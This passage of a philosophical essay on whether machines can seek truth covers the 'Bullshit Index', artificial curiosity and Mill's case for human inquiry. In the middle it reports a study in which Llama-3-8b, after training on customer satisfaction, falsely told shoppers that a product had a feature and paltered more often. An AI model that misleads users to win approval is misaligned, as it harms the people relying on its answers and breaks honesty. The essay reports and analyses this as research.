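The guide in the second row is a systematic liar, and he gets the same score as the honest guide in the first. On Frankfurt's account he should, because a liar has to keep track of what he believes in order to say the opposite. A guide who calls every pond frozen, whatever he thinks, is a perfect bullshitter, but the index gives him no score because a correlation is undefined if the claims never vary. Liang and colleagues also take what they call the model's internal belief from another of its answers, not from its activations.

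Their main experiment took place in a virtual shop. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The assistant, a language model, had data on the products' features. For the cheapest product, the researchers listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or left it out of the data. They compared models before and after training on human approval, in this case customers' immediate satisfaction. The table gives the share of conversations in which one of the models, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

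| What the assistant's table showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |

Training raised the Bullshit Index by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. It also increased satisfaction, with more than 80% of responses now getting the highest rating. Liang and colleagues think the model had lost its commitment to reporting the truth about the products more than it had become confused about them.

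They also looked for *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before training, paltering and unsupported claims harmed customers' decisions about equally. After training, the estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled, making it the most harmful of the four kinds of bullshit in the study. An index that compares claims with beliefs can miss paltering, because a palterer may believe everything he says.

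The effects were smaller outside the shop. Across 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of AI assistant, training raised the frequency of each kind of bullshit by about 8 to 10%. Another language model labelled the responses. It agreed with the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the judges barely agreed with each other. Asking models to reason before answering didn't reliably reduce bullshit, and it led several of them to produce more empty rhetoric and paltering. The models that Liang and colleagues trained were small and are now old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current chatbots.

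Before the training, Llama-3-8b usually told customers the truth when a product lacked the feature, though it had no more need of truth then than afterwards. So its claims became indifferent to truth because it was rewarded for satisfying customers, not because it didn't need truth. Sycophancy arises in the same way, and a shop assistant who works on commission faces a similar temptation. In an earlier paper, several of the same researchers proposed showing the people who rate an answer what would probably happen to a customer who relied on it. The model would still have nothing at stake, but the ratings would take account of the consequences for the customer.

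### Seeking something without needing it

An avalanche dog does not need the buried skiers it searches for. It searches because it wants the game with a rope toy that follows a successful search. A defender of the argument from need can reply that the dog at least wants something, but this replaces the premise that a truth-seeker must need truth with the weaker premise that it must want something that truth helps it get. Many human inquirers would satisfy only the weaker premise. For example, an insurance investigator may want to know how a fire started because she gets paid for finding out.

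Engineers can also give a machine something that resembles wanting to know. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding programs for improving their own predictions, and others have since tried many versions of this artificial curiosity. One version rewards a system for *information gain*, the amount by which an observation reduces the system's uncertainty.

Suppose a robot knows that exactly one of four ponds has thawed, and considers each equally likely. Its uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. It could go to one pond and look. There is a 1 in 4 chance that this is the thawed one, which would remove both bits. Otherwise three ponds remain, and its uncertainty falls only to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. On average it gains

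¼ × 2 + ¾ × (2 − 1.58) ≈ 0.81 bits.

The robot could instead ask a ranger whether the thawed pond is north or south of the road, which has two ponds on each side. Either answer leaves two ponds, so the robot gains exactly 1 bit. A robot that maximises information gain therefore asks the ranger first, then looks at one of the two remaining ponds to gain the second bit. After that, the ponds offer no further reward, so it stops investigating them. Aristotle thought wonder ended in a similar way. People are amazed that no unit, however small, exactly measures both the side and the diagonal of a square, but a geometer who knows the reason would be amazed if one did.

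The details of the reward matter. If a television beside the road showed one of four random patterns every second, each new pattern would carry 2 bits of surprise, so a robot rewarded for surprise would watch forever. A robot rewarded for information gain would stop watching once it had learned that the patterns were random, because no pattern helps to predict the next. Yuri Burda and colleagues saw a version of this problem in 2018, when they put a television in a virtual maze and let a program rewarded for failed predictions change the channels. The program then made much slower progress through the maze.

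Information gain has its own weakness, because it rewards the robot for becoming certain even when it is wrong. If the ranger lies and the robot believes him, the robot still receives the full one-bit reward. Developers can reduce the problem by also scoring the robot's predictions against what it later observes. People have the same weakness, since they can enjoy gossip whether or not it is true.

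Human curiosity came from evolution, which had nothing to do with the love of truth. If that origin doesn't make human curiosity fake, then a machine's curiosity isn't fake just because it was trained with a reward of this kind, even if, as a critic might argue, the reward is only a number that engineers chose to increase. The training doesn't show that the curiosity is genuine either. Nobody knows whether anything in a robot corresponds to the pleasure that Aristotle took in looking.

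Humans don't reliably care about truth either. Weil complained that newspaper readers know some of the news is false, and decide which parts are true according to their own preferences. In a 2013 experiment, Dan Kahan and colleagues asked Americans to interpret a table of figures. When the figures concerned a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When the same figures concerned gun control, those people were much more likely to read them correctly if the result suited their politics. Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed success, but most people will recognise the tendency.

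These people cared a great deal, but about the wrong thing. The child wants to know whether the pond is frozen. A man who has sold fifty tickets for a skating party wants it to be frozen, so she has reason to distrust his answer. For the same reason, courts remove a judge who owns shares in a company whose case she is hearing. A stake in the answer often makes someone a worse inquirer, and a machine without one has an advantage here. But a good judge still cares about reaching the right verdict, and the argument has to rely on this kind of caring.

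### When error costs the seeker nothing

Someone can seek the truth even when an error would have no practical consequences. Suppose a woman reads old newspapers and weather records to find out whether a pond froze on the night she was born. She is seeking the truth, even though nothing in her life depends on the answer and nobody will ever correct her if she gets it wrong.

She would still mind being wrong. But suppose she gets bored and hires a researcher who is even less interested in the question and is paid by the hour, whatever he reports. One newspaper reports that the council cancelled skating that week, and another advertises a skating party. He isn't seeking the truth if he copies down the first answer he finds, but it seems natural to say that he is if he notices the conflict and looks for a third source, even if he does so from habit and soon forgets the answer. What matters is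 that he keeps checking even when his client would never know if he stopped.

Developers could apply this test to machines by giving a system questions with conflicting evidence and comparing how thoroughly it checks when it has reason to expect a score and when it has none. They could also include questions where the true answer would disappoint the user. After its training, the assistant in the virtual shop would do badly, since it usually promised customers a feature it knew nothing about. A system that kept checking in every condition would be acting like Haugeland's physicist when she refuses to go to lunch.

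Defenders of the argument from need have two good replies. The first is that the researcher isn't really indifferent, because he has some professional pride or at least acquired his habits from people who had it. The second is that a machine's persistence comes from developers who want true answers, so the developers are the ones seeking the truth and the machine is their instrument, like a telescope that astronomers use to search for planets.

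The comparison with telescopes is less convincing for a system that decides where to look next. A telescope doesn't notice that two observations conflict and turn to a third star to find out why, but forecasting systems already do something like this when they research a question. They follow goals that people set, but the researcher in the example also works on a client's question with habits that others taught him, and that doesn't stop him from seeking the truth too.

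The remaining disagreement is largely about the word "seek", which we use both for missiles that seek heat and for pilgrims who seek God. If seeking the truth means persistently looking for evidence that could correct one's answer, even when nobody is checking, then a machine can do it without needing truth, and the open question is how well present systems do it. If it also means that the seeker longs to know, then present machines probably don't seek truth, but we can't settle the matter from their test scores or from the fact that humans need truth.

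### Should people go on looking?

The Cosmos Institute says that people seek truth and AI doesn't. Most of its reasons come from Mill and concern what people would lose by not searching, although the claim can sound like one about what machines can't do.

Mill gave three arguments against silencing an opinion. If the opinion is true, silencing it deprives people of the truth. If it is partly true, they miss the part of the truth that their own view lacks. If it is false, they lose the chance to answer it and so to understand why they are right. The third argument applies even to a society with a perfectly accurate machine. People who accepted all its answers without argument would have only true beliefs, but they would hold them in the shallow way that the Institute describes, without knowing which reasons were essential or where a claim stops applying.

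Mill considered a version of the question in *On Liberty* (1859), where he imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange human beings for them, even if they did the work well, because it matters what kind of people do these things as well as what gets done.

The claim that people should keep seeking truth doesn't depend on the claim that machines can't seek it. Suppose a machine proved a theorem by steps that every checking program accepted but nobody could follow. Mathematicians would still want to understand why the theorem was true, and they would have no less reason to try if everyone agreed that the machine had been seeking truth.

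There are practical reasons too. The shop's customers gave their highest ratings to an assistant that was misleading them, and they could have found this out only by checking a product themselves. In Williams's story, people benefit from sharing what they know because they look separately from different places. If they all repeated the answers of the same few systems, they would have fewer independent observations for catching mistakes.

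Nobody can check everything, and people with little free time, like Weil's workers, can check least. They need sources they can trust, and some of those may be machines. The Cosmos Institute's preferred example of a system that leaves room for judgement is Community Notes on the social network X, where users add context to disputed posts. A note becomes more prominent if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. The Institute admits that notes can arrive late, and that some never appear because users can't agree.
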